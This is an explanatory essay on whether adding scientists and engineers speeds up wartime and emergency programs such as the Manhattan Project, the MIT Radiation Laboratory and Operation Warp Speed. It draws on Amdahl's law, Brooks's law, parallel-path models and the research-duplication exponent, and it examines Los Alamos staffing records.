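# Returns to adding scientists and engineers in wartime and emergency programs

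## What it means to ask whether more scientists would have helped

When a government urgently needs a weapon or a medicine, it often moves scientists and engineers onto the problem in a crash program, which spends heavily and accepts waste to finish sooner. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It is much harder to find out how much sooner such a program finishes because of the added people than whether it succeeds.

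Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, tested the first one on July 16, 1945. It is hard to say whether twice as many physicists would have made the test happen a year sooner, a week sooner, or no sooner.

### Three programs

The Manhattan Project's plants in Tennessee and Washington State made the uranium and plutonium, and its Los Alamos laboratory, which started up in spring 1943, turned them into weapons. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) puts the laboratory at a couple of thousand people at most, out of 125,310 on the whole project at its peak in June 1944. That count covers contractors' employees, so it probably leaves out the soldiers who also worked in the laboratory.

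The Radiation Laboratory (Rad Lab) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed microwave radar, which detects ships and aircraft by the short radio waves they reflect. It opened in November 1940 under the committee that later became the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that directed civilian research for the war, and closed at the end of 1945. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) gives its peak size as nearly 4,000 people, while MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later laboratory that took on some of its staff, gives 3,500.

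The US health and defense departments started Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The health department's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) gives the goal as 300 million doses by January 2021. The program involved hundreds of officials and more than $30 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler. Companies did much of the technical work, so the number of officials is a poor guide to the number of researchers. The program, by then renamed, ended on December 31, 2021, according to Packard's *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group*.

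### More results or an earlier date

Extra researchers can produce more results by a given date, or the same result at an earlier date, and a program can do much better on one measure than the other. Gross and Sampat describe a wartime search for malaria drugs in which OSRD supported research or testing on over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. The search yielded chloroquine, which transformed malaria treatment after the war but came too late for the fighting. Soldiers instead took atabrine, a prewar drug, after research showed in 1943 that it was safe and effective. The search therefore succeeded in finding a new treatment, but its benefit to troops during the war came from the work on an existing drug.

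Whether extra people bring the finish date forward depends on whether they work on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. At Los Alamos that chain ran through the supply of plutonium. The laboratory received its first plutonium on February 2, 1945, and larger amounts in May and after (Department of Energy, 2010). The July test used a plutonium bomb. So if the plants had kept to the same dates, twice as many physicists at Los Alamos could have brought the test forward by about eleven weeks at most, unless they had also found a design that needed less plutonium. (The laboratory had scheduled the test for July 4, so it finished twelve days behind its own plan.) The laboratory's deadline, according to *Manhattan District History*, the official record of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), was to have a bomb it could produce once the plants had delivered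 enough uranium or plutonium to use, so being ready much earlier would have gained little.

Some tasks cannot start without the result of an earlier one, a condition called serial dependence. Los Alamos first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium from a reactor might contain an isotope that would set the reaction off too early. Nobody could confirm this until a reactor in Tennessee had made some plutonium to measure. The measurements showed that Seaborg was right, and the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on July 17, 1944. More physicists could not have made the measurements before the reactor produced the sample.

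Extra people can also save time without speeding up any single task. When nobody knows which approach will work, a program can pursue several at once, as parallel paths, and keep whichever succeeds. In May 1942 OSRD had five methods of making bomb material running side by side, and by the following spring it had dropped one and was about to drop another. The people on the abandoned methods contributed nothing to the final product, but they protected the program against a bad first choice. However, one path can delay another. Gross and Sampat report an allegation that American firms were slow to build plants for natural penicillin, made from mold, because chemists in a parallel program might find a way to synthesize the drug and leave the plants worthless.

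### Which people, and when

Without Los Alamos there would have been no bomb in 1945, but that fact about the whole laboratory is almost useless for deciding whether it should have been bigger. That depends on the marginal return, which is the extra result, or the calendar time saved, from adding one more researcher to those already at work.

Suppose 100 chemists test 1,000 compounds a month, or ten each. Ten more chemists arrive and the total rises to 1,040. The average is still above nine, but each newcomer has added only four. Many models of research represent this kind of decline with a single exponent, the parallelization penalty, written λ (lambda). When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output.

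The marginal return also depends on when people join. Each addition requires onboarding time, which includes both the time a newcomer needs to become useful and the time experienced staff lose teaching. Los Alamos spent its first few months largely on planning and on briefings in nuclear physics, so a physicist who arrived then could learn alongside everyone else. One who arrived in spring 1945 would have needed a teacher, and the likely teachers were busy with the bomb. A bigger staff also needs more coordination time, which people spend informing one another, scheduling and reconciling their work instead of doing the task itself.

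Scientists recruited early run a different risk, which is that they may work hard on the wrong thing. In 1943 Los Alamos put most of its weapon-design effort into guns and gave a low priority to implosion, the method that eventually worked for plutonium. Doubling the number of physicists that year might have produced little more than a better plutonium gun, or a few spare people might have advanced implosion by months, and what happened is consistent with either.

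The answer also depends on whom a program adds. Hawkins and colleagues report that Los Alamos needed only a small number of senior scientists, many of whom were eager to come, but that junior scientists and skilled technicians were much harder to find. When James Conant, one of the project's leaders, reinforced the laboratory in the fall of 1944, he sent scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge, but he also hired every civilian machinist he could and arranged for enlisted soldiers to join the work. An industrial engineer came to help with the move into production, and a rocket team at the California Institute of Technology helped buy supplies. Congress's audit office, GAO (2021), reports that Warp Speed's officials looked for similar people. They sought faster visas for technicians and engineers who could install and test foreign equipment, and asked for 16 defense personnel to do quality control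 at two vaccine plants.

Complementary inputs are the things researchers need to be productive, such as machine shops, materials, trial volunteers and computing power. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and past some point additional physicists waiting for the same lathes add almost nothing. Even housing could be the scarce input at Los Alamos, where Hawkins and colleagues report that a shortage of it persistently made it harder for the laboratory to recruit and keep staff.

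### Why the record is hard to read

Los Alamos was run only once, so we can't observe what it would have done with twice as many people. The closest comparison seems to be the Soviet bomb project. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet project took about 600,000 people, and he puts the American total at roughly half a million. The American figure is far above peak employment because it counts everyone who worked on the project at any point during the war. But as one of his readers pointed out, the Soviets had stolen the plans and knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans did not know until July 1945. The similar totals are therefore very weak evidence of what an extra thousand people would have done in either country.

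Comparing different years within one program does not help much, because staff grew along with nearly everything else. According to monthly accounts that another reader posted under Wellerstein's article, the Manhattan Project spent $2 million in January 1943 and $111 million in August 1944, its most expensive month, which came two months after employment peaked. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, put OSRD's spending at $6.2 million in the fiscal year that ended in mid-1941 and $142.5 million two years later. Political backing also grew. Soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt urged Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, to pursue the bomb as fast as possible. If work went faster in 1944 than in 1941, the number of scientists is only one of several possible causes.

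Managers' reasons for adding people also distort the comparison. Conant's reinforcements reached Los Alamos after the plutonium gun had failed, when implosion looked like a long shot and supplies were arriving late. Someone who plotted staffing against delay across many such projects would find the big additions next to the worst delays, and might conclude that the additions had caused them. Managers also send people to projects that already look likely to succeed, which can make added staff seem more effective than they were. Bush, for example, favored the atomic bomb over rockets because he thought the bomb had a better chance of being ready during the war. With both habits at work, a raw correlation between staff and speed could be positive or negative regardless of what the people contributed.

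Another problem is that histories focus on successful programs. Few people now remember the wartime attempt to synthesize penicillin. OSRD chose nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture to do the work, and some scientists promised results within months. The program made little progress and ended once factories were producing large amounts of natural penicillin. What the chemists learned helped later researchers make new penicillins in the 1950s, but the program failed to get the drug to wounded soldiers sooner.

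Forgetting failed projects makes the past look more successful than it was, and it can also mislead us about what caused the successes. Suppose that crowding people onto one approach makes no difference on average but makes the results more extreme, so that some projects finish very early and others collapse. If the histories leave out the projects that collapsed, crowding will seem to speed projects up. This is selection bias, because the cases available to study are not a fair sample of those that occurred.

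Accounts of a successful program can also give some contributors too much of the credit. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, observes that histories of the Manhattan Project have dwelt on the brilliance of the scientists, especially those at Los Alamos, although their work was one of many critical components. Much of the direct testimony about OSRD comes from participants. Gross and Sampat rely partly on this testimony but warn that some of these participants had their own policy agendas.

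### What a fair comparison would need

A counterfactual describes what would have happened if one thing had been different. "Twice as many physicists" is too vague. A useful version specifies when the physicists arrive, what they work on, where they come from, and whether housing and machine shops grow to match. Gross and Sampat note that OSRD had to ration people more than money. Conant's transfers in 1944 took scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge, and a physicist added to Los Alamos in 1943 might well have meant one fewer at the Rad Lab. Everything else has to stay as it was, including the delivery dates for plutonium, and the comparison has to produce a date, not just a longer list of results.

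No available evidence meets all of these conditions. Formal models come closest to a clean comparison, since a modeler can double the staff and change nothing else, but their results are only as reliable as the assumptions about which tasks depend on which. The programs' own records better show what people were waiting for at a given moment. More physicists would not have helped a group that was waiting for a plutonium sample, but they probably would have helped one that was short of junior physicists. Estimating from these records how many weeks the extra staff would have saved takes guesswork. Statistical studies can compare many projects, though few will resemble a bomb laboratory, and they are most convincing when something other than a project's troubles or prospects determined who joined it.

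Researchers can repeat an experiment with AI agents, which they cannot do with a historical program. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Researchers can give the same task to one agent and then to ten, and repeat the runs as often as their budget allows. The results may transfer poorly to human physicists, because agents need no housing and do not tire, but they are directly relevant to what a large supply of AI researchers could do.

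Scientists were scarce in wartime, but economic models of AI research start from the possibility that AI systems could make researchers abundant. The scarce input might then be experimental compute, the computing power used to run AI research experiments rather than to run the AI researchers. How much the extra researchers could add would depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute.

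## Why doubling the staff rarely halves the time

Two people can finish a one-year job in six months only if the work divides cleanly between them and they lose no time consulting each other or doing the same thing twice. Research rarely meets those conditions. Amdahl's law describes projects in which some of the work cannot be divided, Brooks's law adds the time people spend coordinating with one another, and the economists' exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. A fourth model gives the probability of success when a program pursues several approaches in parallel.

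### Amdahl's law and the critical path

Take a project that would occupy one person for a year. A share of it, s, consists of steps that must follow one another, and the rest, p, divides evenly among n people. Measured in years,

time = s + p/n

With s = 0.4 and p = 0.6, two people finish in 0.70 of a year and ten people in 0.46. Ten more people save only another 0.03, and no number of people can finish in less than 0.4 of a year. The greatest possible speedup is 1/s, which here is 2.5.

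The argument comes from a 1967 conference paper on computing, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, by the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl. He doubted that machines with many processors would achieve much. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed went on managing data, and that share had barely changed in ten years. This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. Amdahl thought a specialized machine might halve that share but would almost certainly not cut it by two-thirds, so the maximum speed would be five to seven times that of one processor.

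He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. The same holds for the project above. Cutting the serial steps from 0.4 to 0.2 of a year would let ten people finish in 0.26 of a year, whereas hiring alone could not bring the total below 0.4.

A project usually has several chains of tasks running side by side, and the longest is called the critical path. Paying extra to shorten tasks on that path is called crashing the schedule. Suppose a weapon needs six months of design and then four of construction, while a plant needs eight months to make the material, and a one-month test requires both. The test ends after eleven months. If extra designers cut the design work from six months to three, the test ends only two months sooner, because the weapon is ready after seven months but the material still takes eight. Adding more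 designers would then save no time, so the next person to hire is someone who can speed up the plant.

Managers can also overlap tasks, starting one before all the results of the previous one are in. That shortens the serial part, but people may have to redo work when the remaining results arrive. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) recalls that he and his colleague Merton Peck listed overlap as one of three ways to speed up a weapons project, along with more talent and parallel approaches. They expected each to cost extra. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Scherer took him to mean that a slow project has to pay overhead for longer. So speeding up a very slow project may save money, at least until the savings on overhead run out.

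Amdahl's law treats the size of the job as fixed. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three engineering simulations at Sandia National Laboratories whose serial share was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. On 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021. Sandia's researchers had used the bigger machine to run bigger simulations, and nearly all the additional work was parallel. Gustafson therefore compared the running time with the time one processor would have needed for the bigger problem.

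Under Gustafson's law, ten people who work for a full year, with serial steps taking up 40% of it, do 6.4 times as much work as one person would in that time, but they don't finish any earlier. This suits a laboratory that can always find another useful project. Amdahl's law, which treats the amount of work as fixed, is the better fit for one that has to deliver a particular bomb.

The formula also leaves out complementary inputs. Wikipedia's *Amdahl's law* notes that in computing, the returns to adding processors are even lower if memory and data connections do not grow with them.

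A serial step can be a decision as well as a physical process. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's formula to people who delegate work to AI agents. The serial share is the fraction of decisions that a human has to make because the agent cannot infer them from what it already knows. Liang assumes that this fraction stays constant and that the agent does not learn during the task, and thinks such learning is the most likely reason the model would fail. A laboratory whose director must approve every design change has a similar bottleneck, and adding a good deputy might speed up its work more than adding fifty engineers.

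### Brooks's law

Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the switches between them, but would deliver about 1.8 times the performance, because each would sometimes have to wait for the other.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. His main reasons, according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, are that new people take time to get up to speed, communication grows with the size of the team, and some tasks do not divide well.

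The usual way to model communication is to count pairs. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten people make 45 and twenty make 190. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, states that the expected benefit of splitting up the work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating them grows with the square of that number.

Suppose each pair in the earlier example adds 0.001 of a year, or about two working hours. Then

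time = s + p/n + 0.001 × n(n−1)/2

The fastest team now has eight or nine people and finishes in about 0.503 years. Twenty people take 0.62 years, and thirty-five take 1.01 years, slightly longer than one person working alone.

That result assumes that the whole project stops whenever two people talk. If conversations can happen at the same time, each person on a team of n loses only 2(n−1) hours. The best team then has about two dozen people and finishes in about 0.45 of a year, and making the team much larger does little harm. So coordination time probably limits most teams less than the number of pairs suggests, unless the same few people have to attend every conversation.

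Dividing a laboratory's staff into groups can greatly shorten a project. If 64 people all deal with one another directly, they form 2,016 pairs. If they work in eight groups of eight and only the leaders deal with other groups, they form 224 pairs within the groups and 28 among the leaders, or 252 in all. In the harsh version of the formula, this cuts the time from 2.43 years to 0.66, which is still longer than a single team of nine would take. In the version where conversations run side by side, the 64 people in groups take about 0.42 years and finish sooner than any ungrouped team.

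Grouping only works if the problem can be divided into largely separate parts. According to Wikipedia's article, a bad division can make matters worse by separating programmers whose work is closely connected. Someone must also understand the whole system well enough to divide it, and early in a research program there may be no such person.

The best team size also depends on how fast people work. If better tools cut the divisible work in the harsh version from 0.6 to 0.06, the best team shrinks from eight or nine people to four, because there is less work to share but each pair still needs as much time to coordinate. Liang also finds that the best team size falls as AI agents become more capable, but because people with faster agents produce more work that needs coordinating.

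Onboarding time explains why Brooks's law is about late projects. Suppose five people have four months of work left, or 20 person-months. Five newcomers join, contribute nothing for the first month, and take up half of the experienced staff's time. The team completes 2.5 person-months of work that month, and ten productive people then finish the remaining 17.5 in 1.75 months. The project takes 2.75 months in total, so doubling the staff saves 1.25 months.

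If the original five had only one month left, the same reinforcements would delay the finish by about a week. The break-even point is a month and a half left. Newcomers who arrive earlier than that bring the finish forward, even though the first month looks worse.

A manager who misjudges the schedule can easily add too many people. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes a passage by Brooks about three programmers who have missed a milestone. If their manager decides that the entire schedule was too optimistic, he will calculate that the team needs six more people. Brooks predicts that adding them would lead to a "regenerative disaster", with a poorer product delivered later than if the original three had been given a new schedule.

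Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". He accepted that extra people speed up work that divides easily, such as cleaning hotel rooms, until they start getting in each other's way. According to Wikipedia's article, the software engineer Steve McConnell argued that the law applies only to the final phases of a project, and that managers of chaotic projects often think they are in those phases when they are still months away. Hsia, Hsu and Kung concluded in 1999 that adding people always raises the cost but delays the finish only when tasks depend on one another in certain ways. Tests of the law on project data have had mixed results.

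Newcomers need little teaching if they take over a clearly defined job, such as testing or documentation. For the same reason, a machinist who joins a physics laboratory may be useful within days, while a theorist might need months.

### Parallel paths

Both laws apply to people who join an approach that the program has already chosen. Another use for them is to try a different approach in case the chosen one fails. If each of k approaches has a chance q of working, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

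1 − (1 − q)^k

If each approach has a 0.3 chance of success (q = 0.3), adding a second raises the overall chance by 21 percentage points, to 0.51, and adding a third raises it by 15, to 0.66. Scherer (1966) states in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* that the formula assumes every approach has the same chance of success, cost and duration, and that a second success is worth nothing.

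Trying several approaches at once improves the odds of early success, so a program can finish sooner than if it tried them in turn. In one of Scherer's examples, ten approaches each have a 0.2 chance of working. Running all ten at once gives a 0.89 chance of success after one period. Running them one at a time takes up to ten periods to reach the same odds, but the program can stop as soon as one works. On average, it takes about four and a half periods and pays for only that many approaches.

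Speeding up a program raises its cost more when success must be nearly certain, as it must in a crash program. Scherer calculated that for a 99 percent chance of success, trying all the approaches at once costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading them over 25 periods. For a 50 percent chance, it costs 1.4 times as much.

Much of the thinking on parallel development began at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found the case for it clearest when the program seeks a large technical advance, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

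Scherer's 2011 paper reproduces an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter, and a prototype of any design takes 20 months and costs $10 million. Tests have a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million, and a 60 percent chance of revealing a poor one, which needs another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the expected time is 58 months and the expected cost is $90 million. With two, the expected time falls to 50.8 months and the expected cost to $88 million, because the Air Force is less likely to have to develop a poor design. In this example, Schriever was right that a faster program can also cost less.

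Each further prototype saves less time. Three bring the expected time to 46.5 months and four to 43.9, and by then the cost is rising. No number of prototypes can bring the expected time below 40 months, because even a good design has to go through two 20-month stages. Parallel paths protect the program against bad luck, but they don't shorten the steps that have to be done in sequence.

Scherer objected that Nelson had left out a cheaper plan, in which the Air Force builds one prototype, abandons it if it is poor, and starts another. With up to three attempts, that plan costs $80.4 million on average and takes 65.7 months. It would suit a peacetime project better than a wartime one.

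The independence assumption is the weakest part of the formula. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that all the approaches share a fatal flaw, and that without the flaw each has a 0.6 chance of working. A single approach still has a 0.30 chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is only 0.42 with two approaches and 0.47 with three, and it cannot exceed 0.50 with any number.

Parallel approaches are especially likely to share flaws when one organization runs them all. Scherer argued in 1966 that such approaches tend to follow the thinking the organization's leaders favor, citing the Air Force's early preference for one way of protecting missiles from the heat of reentry. Hiring more people with the same training to work for the same leaders may therefore add fewer independent approaches than the organization chart shows.

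When a program starts every approach at once, researchers also can't use the failure of one to improve the next, although they can exchange ideas as they work side by side. Scherer thought learning from earlier attempts was probably more valuable than exchanging ideas, but he had little evidence.

The wartime uranium and plutonium program shows why a government might pay for several methods at once anyway. According to Scherer's 2011 paper, the ranking of methods for making bomb material changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favorites, but it proved intractable, and officials canceled its production plant in November 1942. If the program had funded only one favorite at the end of 1941, it would have had about an even chance of choosing the centrifuge.

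Keeping several approaches open need not take many people. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* describes managers who continue two or more approaches until they can make a clear choice. Bell Telephone Laboratories did something similar with a microwave relay system, according to Marschak's *Strategy and Organization in a System Development Project* (1962). In 1949 its engineers had two candidate amplifiers and did not know which was better. They kept small-scale work going on the older type while they studied the newer one, which most of them favored by the end of the year. Development of the full system began around 1952 and eventually employed about ninety technical staff. If Bell had hired all ninety in 1949, many would have had to guess which amplifier to design for.

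### The economists' exponent

Economists who study whole industries cannot see who is waiting for whom, so they put all the reasons for diminishing returns into the parallelization penalty, λ:

research output = (researchers)^λ

At λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 1.68. A fixed amount of research then takes about 59 percent of the original time, instead of half. An additional researcher contributes λ times as much as the average one, or three-quarters as much here.

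The exponent became common through the work of economist Charles Jones. Earlier growth models implied that more research effort should bring faster growth. Jones's 1995 article *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* argues that this prediction conflicts with the record of industrial countries and proposes a modified model that fits it, according to his summary in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*.

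The usual explanation for a λ below 1 is duplicated work, which Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the "stepping on toes" effect. Two researchers may independently find the same improvement to inkjet printing, or companies may knowingly race for the same patent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research, also attributes a λ below 1 to duplication among parallel efforts.

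Nobody has measured λ well. Jones and Williams derive a lower bound from three figures for the US economy: a return on research of at least 30 percent, research spending of at least 2.2 percent of output, and productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives about 0.5. They also cite Samuel Kortum's estimate of 0.2 but distrust it, partly because it relies on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adopts 0.75, which earlier work assumed rather than measured. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes about 0.4 from a study of Stockfish, a chess program for which the data are unusually good.

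| λ | Where the value comes from | Output from twice the researchers | Researchers needed for twice the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.68 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | Lower bound in Jones and Williams | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 0.4 | Stockfish, as cited in *GATE* | 1.32 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.2 | Kortum's patent estimate | 1.15 times | 32 times |

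Crash programs add money as well as people, and doubling the budget may raise output less than doubling the staff. *GATE* multiplies the Stockfish figure by 0.35, because research staff grow by a smaller percentage than research spending. This gives an exponent of 0.14, so doubling the budget raises output by only about 10 percent.

The range is wide partly because output per researcher can fall without any duplication. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual two-year schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Those researchers may be duplicating one another's work, or the easy improvements may be gone. These explanations are hard to separate because the number of researchers and the difficulty of the problems rise together over decades. In *Preparing for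 the Intelligence Explosion*, the estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find falls from 3.1 to 2.4 when λ falls from 1 (no duplication) to 0.75. λ is likely to matter more in a three-year program, because the problems have less time to get harder.

A constant λ is also a simplification. Scherer's 2011 paper includes a simulation that treats research projects as darts thrown at random at a board with 100 cells, where a second hit on the same cell is worth nothing. With 100 throws, about 36 were duplicates. Simple probability shows that going from 10 throws to 20 raises the number of different cells hit by 90 percent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.93. The λ falls to 0.68 when going from 50 throws to 100, and to 0.45 from 100 to 200. If researchers choose their problems at random, the penalty from duplication grows as the field fills up.

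Researchers in one laboratory can ask what their colleagues are doing before choosing what to work on, which reduces duplication but takes time. An exponent estimated from a whole economy, where competing companies hide their work, may therefore overstate the duplication in a single program. It could still overstate the total gain from adding staff, because a program with one goal has fewer separate problems to assign.

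The choice of model matters most for very large additions of staff. With 40 percent serial work, Amdahl's law gives two people a speedup of 1.43, and a λ of 0.5 gives 1.41. These are so close that it would be hard to tell which model fits better using data from programs that doubled their staff. With a hundred people, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 2.5, while the exponent gives 10 and sets no upper limit as more people are added.

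### What a program's records should show

If the main limit were steps that must be done in order, the records should often show people waiting for earlier steps to finish. A late shipment or measurement would delay the finish date by about as much as it was late, while adding staff to tasks with time to spare would not change the date. The biggest time savings would come from shortening a step on the critical path, for example by redesigning a part to avoid needing a scarce material.

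If Brooks's law holds, output should fall for some weeks after a large intake and then recover, and experienced staff should complain about meetings and teaching recruits. Recruits with separate, well-defined jobs should become useful sooner than those who join the central design work. Growing laboratories should also keep reorganizing into smaller groups.

If programs succeeded because they tried several approaches at once, there should be abandoned work, and the approach that succeeded should at least sometimes not have been the early favorite. If all the approaches failed for the same reason, they were less independent than their sponsors believed.

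If λ is below 1, total output should rise more slowly than the number of staff, and different groups should occasionally arrive at the same result. This is easier to check at the Rad Lab, which produced many kinds of radar, than at Los Alamos.

The records probably show delays more reliably than duplicated work. People write angry letters about a missing shipment, but two groups that unknowingly run the same experiment may never record the duplication.

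## Los Alamos: what the laboratory's records show

The official history by Hawkins and colleagues provides much of what is known about who worked at Los Alamos and what they had to wait for. David Hawkins finished the volume on the war years in August 1946, but the laboratory did not release it until 1961. He had worked there since May 1943, handling draft deferments and later military personnel, so he knew the staff shortages at first hand and may have slightly overstated them. He warns in his preface that an official record has to leave out many subjective factors. He thought this did little harm, but the history probably understates how much time people lost to quarrels as a result.

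### Who joined and who was missing

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, originally planned for about a hundred scientists and a somewhat larger total staff. In paragraph 3.46, Hawkins and colleagues report that the working population then doubled about every nine months. By May 1945 it had reached 2,231, of whom 1,109 were civilians and 1,055 were soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit of enlisted men with technical skills. (The other 67 were probably members of the Women's Army Corps.)

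The Los Alamos staff doubled every nine months, so at least half of its members had been there for less than nine months. The laboratory had newcomers to teach throughout the war, but a shrinking share of them were scientists. By 1945 the machine shops and the three divisions whose work was closest to the finished weapon employed more than half of the staff, while the research and theoretical divisions stayed small.

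The laboratory gained slightly fewer people than the growth of the detachment suggests, because some of the soldiers had already worked there as civilians. The laboratory's scientists were 29 years old on average, so most were liable to the draft, and in February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring its contractors' employees under 22. The Army drafted the laboratory's youngest specialists and then assigned them back to Los Alamos in uniform. Most of the other soldiers were new to the laboratory. In November 1943, when junior scientists were extremely hard to find, the laboratory learned that it could have graduates of an Army training program. By May 1945, 29 percent of the detachment had college degrees.

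Security rules worsened the shortage of junior scientists and skilled technicians by keeping the laboratory's recruiters away from universities, so a dean from Brown University and an official of the national register of scientists looked for young people on its behalf. Pay was another obstacle. The laboratory proposed a salary scale in June 1943 but did not get approval until February 1944, and it had no system for promotions in the meantime. Because it had to pay technicians the going rate, they often earned more than the young scientists who ranked above them.

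The laboratory also struggled to find a chief engineer. The first choice turned the job down in 1943, and by May 1944 the engineering group had its fourth leader, counting a temporary one. The group supervised one of the two main machine shops, and Hawkins and colleagues attribute much of that shop's trouble to the failure to build an adequate engineering staff. Nobody had foreseen what workers and equipment the shop would need, a problem that another dozen physicists would not have fixed.

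Sometimes one person could fill a gap in expertise. Most of the physicists had trained in nuclear physics and knew little about the motion of fluids, which they needed to understand to make implosion work. According to paragraph 2.9, apart from the mathematician John von Neumann's contributions, most of the simple physical insight into the subject came from discussions with the British consultant Geoffrey Taylor.

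### The reorganization of August 1944

In the first half of 1944, the laboratory's two weapon programs offered a rough comparison between a stable program and a fast-growing one. The gun program kept a constant level of activity and ran smoothly. The implosion program had serious organizational and technical problems, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute in paragraph 7.8 to its rapid increase in size and importance. This is consistent with Brooks's law, but implosion was also the harder problem and would probably have been the more troubled program at any size.

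But it was the plutonium gun that failed. Tests had shown by early July that its design was sound, though by then the laboratory knew it would never use the gun. Measurements on plutonium from Tennessee had confirmed that the reaction would start too early in a gun. Implosion was fast enough to avoid this, so it became the only way to use the plutonium from the plant in Washington State.

In August Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, with one new division for the physics of the weapon and another for explosives. Paragraph 9.20 is the best evidence on what happened to the people who had been working toward the plutonium gun. The change freed a number of chemists and physicists, whom the implosion program readily absorbed. This was probably easy because they already had security clearances and housing. Any scientist on the staff could also attend a weekly colloquium on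 the laboratory's problems, so most of them probably knew roughly what the implosion groups were trying to do.

The laboratory needed more people, so the personnel director and two colleagues recruited civilian scientists and technically trained soldiers from other Manhattan Project laboratories. According to paragraph 9.38, the new divisions grew to several times their initial size. They subdivided as they grew, and the explosives division went from three groups in September 1944 to seven the following August.

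The theoretical division grew more easily than the plant that cast explosives. The division added three groups to its existing five and, according to Hawkins and colleagues, ran itself with little trouble. Its members needed few machines and had little to do with purchasing or construction. The plant had to grow faster than new buildings and staff arrived, and it was constantly training people. Soldiers made up more than 90 percent of its staff, and Hawkins and colleagues give them most of the credit for its success.

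The hiring does not seem to have seriously delayed the implosion bomb. On August 7, 1944, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, gave the Army's chief of staff a revised timetable. According to the Department of Energy, he promised small implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. The first test came on July 16, sixteen days after that quarter ended, which was a small delay for a method that had looked unlikely to succeed when Groves made his forecast. This is much weaker evidence that the hiring helped, because Groves may have counted on the new staff when he set the dates.

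The result does not contradict Brooks's law either, because Los Alamos had most of a year left for newcomers to make up for the time their colleagues spent teaching them.

### Boards, committees and the people who sat on them

In 1943 Oppenheimer ran the laboratory with the help of a Governing Board of division leaders and senior administrators. For the first eight months the Board spent perhaps two-thirds of its time on matters such as housing, transport and pay. A request for one pickup truck went up to the Board, and in May its members decided who would get the last six apartments. Senior scientists spent time on trucks and apartments because both were scarce. The number of people who had to talk to one another does not explain this, because the laboratory was still small.

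By mid-1944 the Board had far too much to do, and Oppenheimer replaced it with an Administrative Board of nine members and a Technical Board of sixteen (paragraph 9.4). Five people sat on both. The Technical Board could not keep up with the problems of implosion, and it stopped meeting as more specialized committees took over its work.

One committee, started in August 1944, dealt mainly with buying parts for the finished weapons and testing them with the Air Force. Another, started in December, scheduled experiments, shop time and the use of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for the bombs), and invited different people depending on the subject. In March 1945 the laboratory added the six-member Cowpuncher Committee, so called because its job was to "ride herd on" the implosion program. Twice a month it reported on the progress of every group involved, the work in the shops and the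 state of purchasing.

Small committees with narrow subjects spared most of the staff from meetings, but a few leaders sat on many of them, as the membership lists in paragraphs 9.4 to 9.11 show. Robert Bacher, who led the new weapon physics division, sat on both boards, on two of the scheduling committees and on a three-man committee that planned experiments with uranium metal. Captain William Parsons sat on both boards and the Cowpuncher Committee, chaired another scheduling committee and ran the ordnance division. Hiring two hundred more physicists would have given these men more to coordinate in the same number of hours.

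The divisions also depended on one another. Before the ordnance division could change a part to make it easier to manufacture, it had to check with both of the new divisions, because the change might violate either one's requirements. The two new divisions worked on different parts of the same problem and had to share equipment and sometimes people.

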